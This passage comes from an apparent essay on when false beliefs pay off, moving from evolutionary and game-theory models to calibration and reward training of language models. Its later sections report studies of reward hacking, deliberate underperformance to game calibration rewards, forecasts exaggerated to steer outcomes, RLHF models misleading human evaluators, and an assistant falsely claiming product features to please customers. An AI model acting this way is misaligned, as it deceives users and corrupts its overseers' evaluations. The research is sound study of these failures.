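Their model also suggests that only a strong bias in reading evidence leads a learner to the wrong belief. Suppose a learner is trying to decide whether a coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, and the truth is 40%. If the learner mistakes one tails in ten for heads, the coin seems to land heads 46% of the time, and the learner still ends up favoring 40%. To reach the wrong conclusion in the long run, the learner would have to misread more than a sixth of the tails.

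McKay and Efferson conclude that error management favors false beliefs only if some constraint rules out accurate ones or prevents people from using them well. For example, the brain circuits needed for Bayesian reasoning might use too much energy. Or an animal might be able to flee only when it thinks a predator is more likely present than absent. With accurate beliefs, it would ignore a 5% risk of death, so an animal that exaggerated the risk enough to flee would live longer. The exaggeration makes up for a decision rule that ignores how harmful each kind of mistake would be. McKay and Efferson say the theory still lacks an explanation of why such constraints would exist.

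Better information can also remove the need for a bias. In the simulations in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* (2022), individuals acting alone or in small groups evolved a bias toward avoiding the costlier mistake. Large cooperative groups did not, because they could detect most threats with few false alarms by pooling what their members noticed.

### Beliefs that affect the believer's health

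McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that are useful in themselves. A smoke detector's false alarm does not qualify, because a detector that caught every fire without false alarms would be better. They rejected delusions, religious belief and several other candidates, and accepted only positive illusions, which are unrealistically favorable beliefs about oneself, one's future or the people one loves.

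One study looked at men with AIDS in the late 1980s, when the disease was usually fatal. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low, even after the researchers controlled for age, symptoms and several other factors. This is only a correlation, and something the researchers did not measure may have influenced both outlook and survival.

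If hope does prolong life, perhaps by reducing the body's response to stress, a better decision rule can't replace it. A realistic patient could choose the same treatments as an optimistic one but would not get the same physical benefit. That benefit comes from holding the belief, not from its being false, so an optimist who turned out to be right about the illness would gain just as much.

The evidence is still disputed. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett report that some commentators on their earlier work found no convincing case of a useful false belief, while others thought such cases so common that nobody should have presumed otherwise.

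### Errors that offset other errors

A false belief can also earn more than a true one because it offsets another flaw. The overcautious trader, for example, gained by believing that the 60% coin lands heads 88% of the time. Noisy perception provides another example.

Suppose a worker can accept or refuse dangerous jobs. The worker earns 3 points for each job and loses 100 for an accident, and every job has a 5% chance of an accident. The worker estimates that chance as 1% half the time and 9% the other half, so the estimates are right on average. The worker accepts only the jobs estimated at 1% and expects to gain 2 points from each, but loses 2 on average. Choosing the jobs that look safest also selects those whose danger the worker has underestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

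A worker who treated every impression of 1% as 5% would refuse these jobs and lose nothing. Steiner and Stewart (2016) show in *Perceiving Prospects Properly* that, for similar reasons, the best way to perceive probabilities overweights unlikely events and underweights likely ones. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in how people choose between gambles. Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024) likewise find in *Risk Perception* that a decision-maker with noisy perception does best to sample unlikely events more than their probability warrants.

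In the worker's case, the distortion makes the final belief more accurate. A worker who knew how noisy the impressions were and how dangerous jobs generally are would arrive at the same 5% using Bayes' rule. The distortion is an error only if we compare the final belief with the raw impression instead of the truth.

### Overconfidence in contests

In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2011) model two individuals who can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each individual's estimate of the other's strength is off by a fixed amount and is equally likely to be too high or too low. Each claims the resource only if they think they are stronger.

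If r is more than 1.5 times c, the population settles on overconfidence: everyone overestimates their own strength by exactly the size of the perception error. To see why, suppose you face such a rival, who looks slightly stronger than you. There are two possibilities, which we can treat as equally likely:

- You have underestimated the rival, who claims the resource and wins the fight. You lose c.
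- You have overestimated the rival and are really the stronger. Half the time the rival stays away and you get r. The other half you fight and win, which leaves you with r − c.

On average, claiming earns r/2 − 3c/4, which is positive when r is more than 1.5 times c. If the resource is worth 2 (r) and a fight reduces the payoff by 1 (c), claiming earns 0.25 and backing down earns nothing. An unbiased individual who follows the rule backs down, while an overconfident one claims the resource.

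Overconfidence spreads in Johnson and Fowler's model because the rule "claim only if you think you are stronger" leaves out the value of the resource, the cost of a fight and the chance that the rival will stay away. An individual with accurate beliefs who considered these factors would make the same claims and do equally well. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that careful calculation could produce the same behavior, but argue that evolution may have favored overconfidence as a simpler shortcut.

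Whether selection favors overconfidence or underconfidence depends on how much the resource is worth relative to the cost of a fight. When the resource is worth less than a third of that cost, the population can settle on underconfidence. In the version of the model with normally distributed perception errors, selection favors overconfidence when the resource is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost and underconfidence when it is worth less. Unbiased self-assessment is stable only exactly at that threshold. In both versions, larger perception errors lead to larger biases.

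Rivals in this model can't observe each other's overconfidence, so it does not work as a bluff.

### Errors that change what rivals do

A bias that rivals can observe may raise earnings for a different reason. Suppose two farmers bring grain to the same market, where the price of a sack is $12 minus $1 for every sack the two bring. If growing grain costs nothing and both farmers know how the price is set, each brings 4 sacks and earns $16.

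Now suppose one farmer wrongly believes that the price is 15 minus the total, and the other knows of the mistake. The optimist plans to bring more grain, so the accurate farmer brings less to keep the price from falling too far. The optimist brings 6 sacks and the accurate farmer 3, and the price is $3. The optimist earns $18 and the accurate farmer $9.

If the rival does not know about the mistake and still brings 4 sacks, the optimist brings 5.5 and earns only $13.75. The optimism raises earnings only by changing how many sacks the rival brings.

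An accurate farmer could also earn $18 by promising to bring 6 sacks, if the rival believed the promise. But once the rival had cut back to 3, the accurate farmer could earn $20.25 by bringing 4.5 sacks instead. The rival can foresee this and so has no reason to cut back. The optimist sincerely wants to bring 6 sacks, so the false belief has the same effect as a binding contract.

*What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game, a player benefits from some degree of distortion in how they see the payoffs. If selection makes types with higher payoffs grow faster, as in the replicator equation, it will not eliminate such distortions. Their 2003 working paper traces the benefit to the distortion's effect on opponents' play, and *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences* (2005) applies their method to overconfidence.

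Small distortions cost very little. If the farmer believes that the price is 12.3 minus the total and the rival does not notice, the farmer loses about 2 cents, because earnings hardly change near the best choice. If the rival does notice, the farmer gains 38 cents.

A false belief that benefits one player may harm everyone once it spreads. If both farmers' beliefs adjust until neither would gain from a different one, each believes that the price is 14.4 minus the total, and each earns $11.52 instead of the $16 they would earn with accurate beliefs. But a farmer who alone corrected the mistake would earn $10.24.

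This mechanism works only if opponents know something about the bias. In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) write that the literature suggests selection favors plain material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. Heifetz and colleagues show that distortions can survive even if opponents observe them imperfectly. The optimistic farmer must also fail to learn from the price, which turns out to be $3 when the farmer expected $6.

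### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Since a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, machine learning researchers have studied violations of this assumption under the name "performative prediction".

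Suppose a charity has a 60% chance of reaching its fundraising target if a well-known forecaster announces 60%. Donors prefer to give to campaigns they expect to succeed, so each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.4 points. The forecaster knows this and receives a penalty equal to the squared error.

| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement | Average penalty |
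|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | **0.232** |
| 90% | 72% | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.240 |

Only the forecast of 60% comes true as stated, but 80% gets the lowest penalty. The average penalty is the sum of two parts:

(announced chance − true chance)² + true chance × (1 − true chance).

The first part measures inaccuracy and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is. By announcing 80%, the forecaster accepts some inaccuracy to make the outcome more predictable. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster does best by announcing about 73%, which makes the true chance about 65%.

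A better decision rule can't make the forecaster report honestly here, because the forecaster already has true beliefs and knows that announcing 80% will make the chance 68%. Only the announcement is false, and it earns a higher reward than an accurate one would.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-paid forecast is almost never one that comes true as stated. For squared error and two outcomes, when the best forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100%,

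announced chance − true chance = influence × (announced chance − 50%),

where influence is how much the true chance moves per point of forecast. For the charity, this is 0.4 × 30, or 12 percentage points. Forecasters who can make their predictions more likely to come true therefore exaggerate, and they exaggerate more the further the forecast is from 50%.

A forecast can also be accurate and harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The average penalty is 0.09 for 10% or 90% and 0.24 for 60%, so the scoring rule doesn't favor the forecast that keeps the bank safe over the one that makes a run likely. With the paper's response curve, the forecast with the lowest penalty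 is that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly inaccurate, because publishing it makes the true chance about 95%, but its average penalty is only 0.054.

A calibrated predictor can also choose poorly among self-fulfilling forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it helps to cause and still have the highest possible average loss.

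Designers can reduce the problem by changing the reward. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that keep the error arbitrarily small. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on them might forecast badly where accuracy earns little. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

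Another remedy is to change how the system learns. Suppose a program repeatedly adjusts its forecast to match the charity's measured success rate, ignoring the forecast's own effect on the outcome. If it starts by forecasting 50%, the charity succeeds 56% of the time. It then forecasts 56%, the success rate rises to 58.4%, and so on until both settle at 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts. Under the same scoring rule, a reinforcement learner that tries different forecasts and keeps whichever scores best would settle on 80%.

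A program that learns from outcomes taken as given has no incentive to steer them, but its forecasts still influence them. In the bank example, a program that starts slightly above 60% will drift up to 90%, and one that starts slightly below will drift down to 10%. Both end up with accurate forecasts, though one has helped to cause a bank run.

Prediction markets offer some protection too. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little influence on the price, the market's forecast ends up close to one that comes true as stated. A small trader can't profit by steering the outcome, so the best strategy is to bet on what will happen given the market's forecast.

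### What separates reward from accuracy

A false belief or statement can earn more than a true one in only two cases. In the first, a constraint keeps an accurate agent from choosing the best action, as when its decision rule ignores possible losses or it cannot make binding promises. In the second, the belief or statement itself affects the believer's body, rivals or the event it describes. Otherwise, an accurate agent can copy whatever the mistaken one does, and will have the advantage when circumstances change.

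## Does training on reward make language models overconfident?

Evidence that training on reward can make language models overconfident dates back to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report compared the model's performance on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning.

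*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints these charts and explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model gives too much probability to all the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down slightly would improve its logarithmic score, so training has not yet reached an optimum. A network flexible enough to make such simple corrections should finish pretraining with little of this kind of error.

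Later work found the same pattern in other models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that nearly all the pretrained models it tested were well calibrated, including some with a billion parameters or fewer. It also compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than a third that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The first two learned from the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, but DPO does not use one. This suggests that the training objective matters more than fine-tuning as such, although the comparison covers only one model family.

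Most of these studies measure expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. On the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the certain predictor has a calibration error of 40 percentage points and the 60% predictor has none. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an error of 21 points for GPT-4o and 25 points for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with fine-tuning and DPO. Its method, which uses a pretrained model's confidence as a guide, reduced these errors to 7 and 5 points.

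*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to the conversational format as another possible cause of overconfidence. Models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

A well-calibrated pretrained model will make things up. If someone asks for a birthday that its training text doesn't contain, the model spreads its probability over many dates and names one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An assistant that says "I don't know" instead departs from the probabilities it learned in pretraining, and this makes it more useful. So some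 loss of calibration after pretraining is harmless, but it is harmful when the model sounds surer of answers that are no more likely to be right.

### Tests that reward guessing

A binary reward, which scores answers only as right or wrong, gives a model no incentive to admit doubt. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give partial credit.

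*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how scoring models by accuracy distorts comparisons. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

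One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above t. With a 60% chance of being right, answering earns 0.2 points on average if the penalty is 1 point, and loses 0.6 if it is 3.

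Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative total scores, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a 3-point penalty means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

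The same experiment tested a remedy in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would have left it out. When the questions included the scoring rule, the remedy raised scores at every penalty.

These results show that models answer too readily and that common tests favor models that do, but not that the tests caused the behavior. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests contribute to it, because developers choose data, methods and models according to test scores. Experiments that change the training reward give more direct evidence.

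### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and then state how confident they were in it. They compared the usual binary reward with

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Binary reward pays 0.60 on average whatever confidence the model states. The new reward pays 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%.

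With the squared-error penalty, the model still gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore gets 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance gets 0.16.

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it in one set of runs on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, and in another on 15,000 mathematics problems. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions. They also tested the models on datasets not used in training, and tried an alternative that takes more computation, in which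 a second language model learns to predict whether the first one's answers are right.

| Training data and method | Accuracy on similar questions | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| HotpotQA: binary reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| HotpotQA: binary reward and second model | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
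| HotpotQA: calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Mathematics: binary reward | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
| Mathematics: binary reward and second model | 72.9% | 10 | 52.5% | 33 |
| Mathematics: calibration reward | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

The HotpotQA model trained with binary reward closely resembles the predictor who is certain of heads. It was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, the same error it would have had if it always claimed 100% confidence. The same holds on the other datasets, where it was right 54% of the time and had a calibration error of 46 points. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

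The pretrained model was already badly overconfident before training with binary reward, however. Training on HotpotQA lowered its calibration error there from 53 to 37 points because more of its answers became correct. On the unfamiliar datasets, where accuracy barely improved, the training made its stated confidence worse. The pretrained model's overconfidence doesn't contradict the GPT-4 charts, which used the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the options, whereas Damani and colleagues asked their model to write down a number. A model can assign sensible probabilities to answers and still be poor at stating them.

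The calibration reward fixed most of the problem on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the gain came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward mattered much more. The calibration error on HotpotQA was 34 points with the analysis but only binary reward, compared with 9 points with the calibration reward but no analysis.

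### When deliberate errors pay

If the reward for calibration is the squared-error penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues' formula removes this incentive by adding a bonus for correctness, so that an honest attempt earns p² on average and a deliberate error earns nothing.

The bonus for correctness is not enough if the penalty is logarithmic. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly gets an average bonus of 0.60 and an average penalty of 0.673, for a net score of -0.073. A deliberately wrong answer given with almost no confidence scores close to zero, so it beats an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. A larger bonus lowers that cutoff but can't remove it. As the chance of being right falls toward zero, the expected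 penalty shrinks more slowly than the expected bonus, so the penalty is always larger for hard enough questions. Damani and colleagues prove that scoring rules with bounded penalties avoid the problem if the bonus is large enough.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that models learn to fail on purpose. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model after training on a version of HotpotQA with some sources removed.

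| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared-error penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If the squared-error penalty is doubled, a model earns more reward by answering wrongly than by trying to be right whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, so even a bounded penalty can be too large. The relative drop in accuracy was largest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%.

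That response is honest, and Kalai and colleagues would welcome it where errors do serious harm. But the developer who chose this reward may not have intended a 50% cutoff. On a difficult mathematics dataset, both the doubled penalty and the logarithmic reward reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on the easier problems, where a model trained on correctness alone solved 53%. On another mathematics dataset, the same two rewards did little harm.

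A logarithmic penalty can work if it is small enough. Tan and colleagues scaled it down by a factor of about 5.3, so that failing deliberately earns more reward than trying only when an answer has less than about a 0.5% chance of being right. Accuracy then stayed close to that of the model trained with binary reward. They also suggest preventing the model from stating confidences below that level.

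Safe rewards can still differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the squared-error rule lowers the expected reward by 0.04 whether the model states 80% or 40% instead of 60%. Tan and colleagues also tested a rule that gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Under this rule, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by about 0.077, while stating 40% lowers it by only about 0.038. A model that can't estimate its chances perfectly should therefore lean toward stating lower confidence. In most of their experiments, rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily produced less of it than rewards that penalize underconfidence more heavily.

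A rule that gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly can still produce poor results, though. On the easier problems in the difficult mathematics dataset, accuracy was 33% with the cautious rule, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded. The theory describes which behavior earns the most reward, but training may not find it.

### How normalization can undo a scoring rule

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that one step in the training algorithm can make a model extremely overconfident even when the scoring rule is good. They studied outcomes that involve chance, such as the results of biological experiments. The model stated a probability for each outcome and received the logarithmic score as its reward.

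GRPO, the algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group contains two forecasts for the 60% coin, one of 60% and one of 70%. Before this division, the 70% forecast scores 0.077 above the group's average if the coin lands heads and 0.144 below if it lands tails. Heads is more common, but the 70% forecast is still 0.011 below on average, so training with subtraction alone correctly makes it less likely.

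Dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into 1. The 70% forecast then gains 1 on 60% of flips and loses 1 on the rest, for an average gain of 0.2. Training therefore favors 70% over 60%, and would next favor 80% over 70%, and so on up to the highest forecast available. With two responses, the division preserves only which forecast did better, regardless of how wrong each was, so the scoring rule behaves like a binary reward.

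Bereket and Leskovec show that the bias has the same direction for larger groups, although the numbers differ. When most forecasts are above 50%, their scores vary more after tails than after heads. Dividing by this larger spread weakens the penalty for overconfidence.

They tested this first on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". Standard GRPO pushed the forecasts to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. The calibration error was 24 points, compared with 0.2 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a model of about 4 billion parameters, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 29 points with the division and 4 without it. Two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

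Accuracy was nearly the same in every case, at about 75% on the artificial questions and 67% to 68% on the biological ones, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Scoring the model's own probability

A developer could score the probability with which a model chooses its answer, instead of asking the model to write down its confidence. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) shows that the obvious way to do this with reinforcement learning teaches a model to prefer wrong answers.

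Suppose a model chooses the right answer with a probability of 60% and two wrong answers with probabilities of 30% and 10%. The reward is 1 minus the squared error of the chosen answer's probability, with 1 as the target for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right answer gets 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. The wrong answers get 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, and 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. The least likely wrong answer gets the highest reward because a low probability is a good forecast for a wrong answer. The average reward is 0.876. The right answer gets less than that, so the usual update makes it less likely. With only two possible answers, both get the same reward and the model learns nothing.

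The cause is a missing term in the gradient. Changing the model's parameters changes how often it chooses each answer. It also changes the reward for each answer, because the reward depends on the model's probabilities. The usual update treats rewards as fixed, so it ignores this second effect. In one of Yuan's runs, accuracy on questions about the strength of sentiment in a text fell from 63.6% to 11.1%.

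One solution is to train the probability directly, with the squared error as the loss. Another is to keep reinforcement learning but set the reward to correctness minus the chosen answer's probability. In the example, the right answer would get a reward of 0.4 and the wrong ones −0.3 and −0.1. Both methods restored accuracy to about 62%. Damani and colleagues' method does not have this problem, because the model writes its confidence as part of the response. The reward for writing "60%" does not depend on how likely the model was to write it.

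When the correct answers are known in advance, a developer may not need reinforcement learning for this. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Decision Models* that applying a scoring rule directly as a loss has the same optimum as the corresponding reward, without the randomness of sampling answers.

### Collapse to a single answer

A model can state its confidence accurately and still never mention the alternatives. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model that predicts the coin does best by answering "heads, 60%" every time, and the user can infer the chance of tails. But if a doctor asks about a patient's symptoms, the doctor can't infer from "tuberculosis, 40%" which other diagnoses make up the remaining 60%.

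In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) address this by training a model to list several answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list minus the average squared error of the confidences. For the coin, listing heads at 60% and tails at 40% earns 0.76 on average, while listing heads at 100% and tails at 0% earns 0.60.

They tested the method on Qwen3-8B with medical cases that have several plausible diagnoses. They compared models trained to list three diagnoses with models trained to give one, which attempted each case three times. On a diversity scale where 1 means all three answers differ, the model with binary reward scored 0.62 and the model with the single-answer calibration reward scored 0.50, so rewarding calibration had not prevented the collapse. Training on lists with the calibration reward raised diversity to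 1 and the share of correct diagnoses from 65% to 77%.

The first diagnosis on the lists was correct less often than the single-answer model's diagnosis, in 43% of cases compared with 55%. On programming tasks, by contrast, the accuracy of the first program rose from 27% to 48%, and the model used about half as many tokens to produce three programs.

### Unfamiliar questions

Calibration on familiar questions carries over only partly to new ones. Training with Damani and colleagues' reward left a calibration error of 3 points on HotpotQA but 21 points on the six other datasets. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. Brief supervised training before reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced the calibration error on other datasets from 25 to 18 points, but also lowered accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%.

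Yuan found a similar gap in small models that choose from a list of labels. Their calibration error was about 1.5 points on familiar types of question and up to 22 points on sets of labels they had not seen in training. Ordinary supervised training, followed by a single adjustment that made all probabilities less extreme, brought the average error on the new label sets to 12 points. Yuan also tested four methods that learn from right-or-wrong feedback, and none did better, even after a similar adjustment.

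A scoring rule rewards accurate confidence only on the training questions. A model could earn that reward by learning how often it is right on HotpotQA, without learning to recognize when a question is outside its knowledge. The improvement on other datasets suggests that Damani and colleagues' model learned more than this, but a 21-point gap is still large.

### Learning from incomplete or mistaken feedback

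After release, a system often learns only whether the option it chose was right. Developers commonly train on the successes and discard the failures. Yuan compared this with a method that learns from both successes and failures, applying the squared error to the probability of each chosen option. The comparison used 5,000 simulated interactions in which the system sorted customers' messages to a bank.

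Training on successes alone raised accuracy from 85.1% to 90.5%, but it also raised the calibration error from 6.3 to 7.8 points. Training on failures as well raised accuracy to 93.1% and cut the error to 2.5 points. On an emotion-recognition task, where the starting model was often wrong, the calibration error was 26 points with successes alone and 5 points with failures included. Training only on successes gives a model no direct evidence that it was too confident when it failed. Yuan ran the successes-only method just once per task, but the differences are large.

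Even complete feedback can be wrong. Yuan reversed a random 20% of the verdicts, so that an answer with a 95% chance of being right received a favorable verdict only 77% of the time. The model's average confidence settled at 74.3%, almost exactly the 74.4% that the reversed verdicts implied. Its confidence matched the feedback well but was 16 points off when measured against the true answers. The formula

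corrected confidence = (stated confidence − error rate) / (1 − 2 × error rate)

reduced this to 5 points. It works only if the errors are random and someone knows how common they are, so it can't help when a grader consistently accepts the same false answer.

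## Does reward change what a model believes or only what it says?

If a grader's mistakes are random, a model still earns the most by giving the right answer. Predictable mistakes are a more serious problem, because a model can earn extra reward by giving false answers wherever the grader will accept them.

Suppose a model sees how 1,000 flips of the 60% coin landed and reports each result. The grader gives a point for each report that matches a written log, but the log is wrong about 100 flips. If the mistakes are random, honest reports earn 900 points, and no other strategy does better on average. But suppose all the mistakes fall among 125 flips that took place at night. A model that reports the daytime flips honestly and the opposite of what it saw at night earns 875 + 100 = 975 points. To do this, it must know how the coin landed. A model that also knows exactly which entries are wrong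 can earn 1,000.

Asking the model for its confidence doesn't help. Under the calibration reward from the last section, reporting the false result of a night flip with 80% confidence earns 0.64 points on average, while reporting the true result earns at most 0.04. The scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts of the grader's verdict, which here differs from the truth.

A model could also earn 1,000 points by sincerely believing the log. In a second task, also worth 1,000 points, a sensor could check the model's answers against the coin itself.

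| System | Points from the grader | Points from the sensor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how the coin landed and always says so | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Believes the log and always repeats it | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Knows both and gives each checker the answer it accepts | 1,000 | 1,000 | **2,000** |

The system that earns the most reward has accurate beliefs about both the world and the grader's errors, and it reports whatever the grader will accept. In the frog example, adding tasks that depended on the truth favored accurate perception. Adding such tasks here favors accurate beliefs but does nothing to make the system's reports to the grader honest.

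Training may not produce a model that has accurate beliefs but gives false reports when they are rewarded. Reward can strengthen false reports only if the model sometimes makes them, and the model must be able to tell when the grader is likely to be wrong. Experiments can test whether this happens in real language models, but the answer depends on how researchers measure what a model believes.

### Persuasive wrong answers

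In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes answers better or only more convincing. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually rewards a model with the score given by a second model trained to predict human judgments.

The researchers trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, they based the reward on only the two simplest tests for each program, to imitate a hurried human reviewer. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the answers, with time limits of 3 minutes for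 the readers and 10 minutes for the students.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

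The share of correct answers barely changed. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when arguing for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that reviewers wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

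This experiment measured answers and human judgments, so it can't show whether the models knew their answers were wrong. Persuasive arguments earn more reward and so become more common, even if the model believes the mistaken view.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but theirs did little better than chance on the new model. The new model may not have represented its programs as flawed, or it may have done so in a form that the probe couldn't read.

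### Comparing claims with beliefs

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure belief and speech separately. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for the truth. In their experiment, a language model acts as a shop assistant that can see a list of product features, while the customer can see only the prices. The customer asks for a particular feature, and the researchers vary what the list shows about the cheapest product.

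The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF that rewarded customer satisfaction.

| What the list shows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The list does not specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one case, a customer wanted a microwave oven with a quick-start button, but the list of three ovens didn't specify whether the cheapest had one. Before training, the assistant told the customer that the list didn't specify this. After training, it claimed that all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest.

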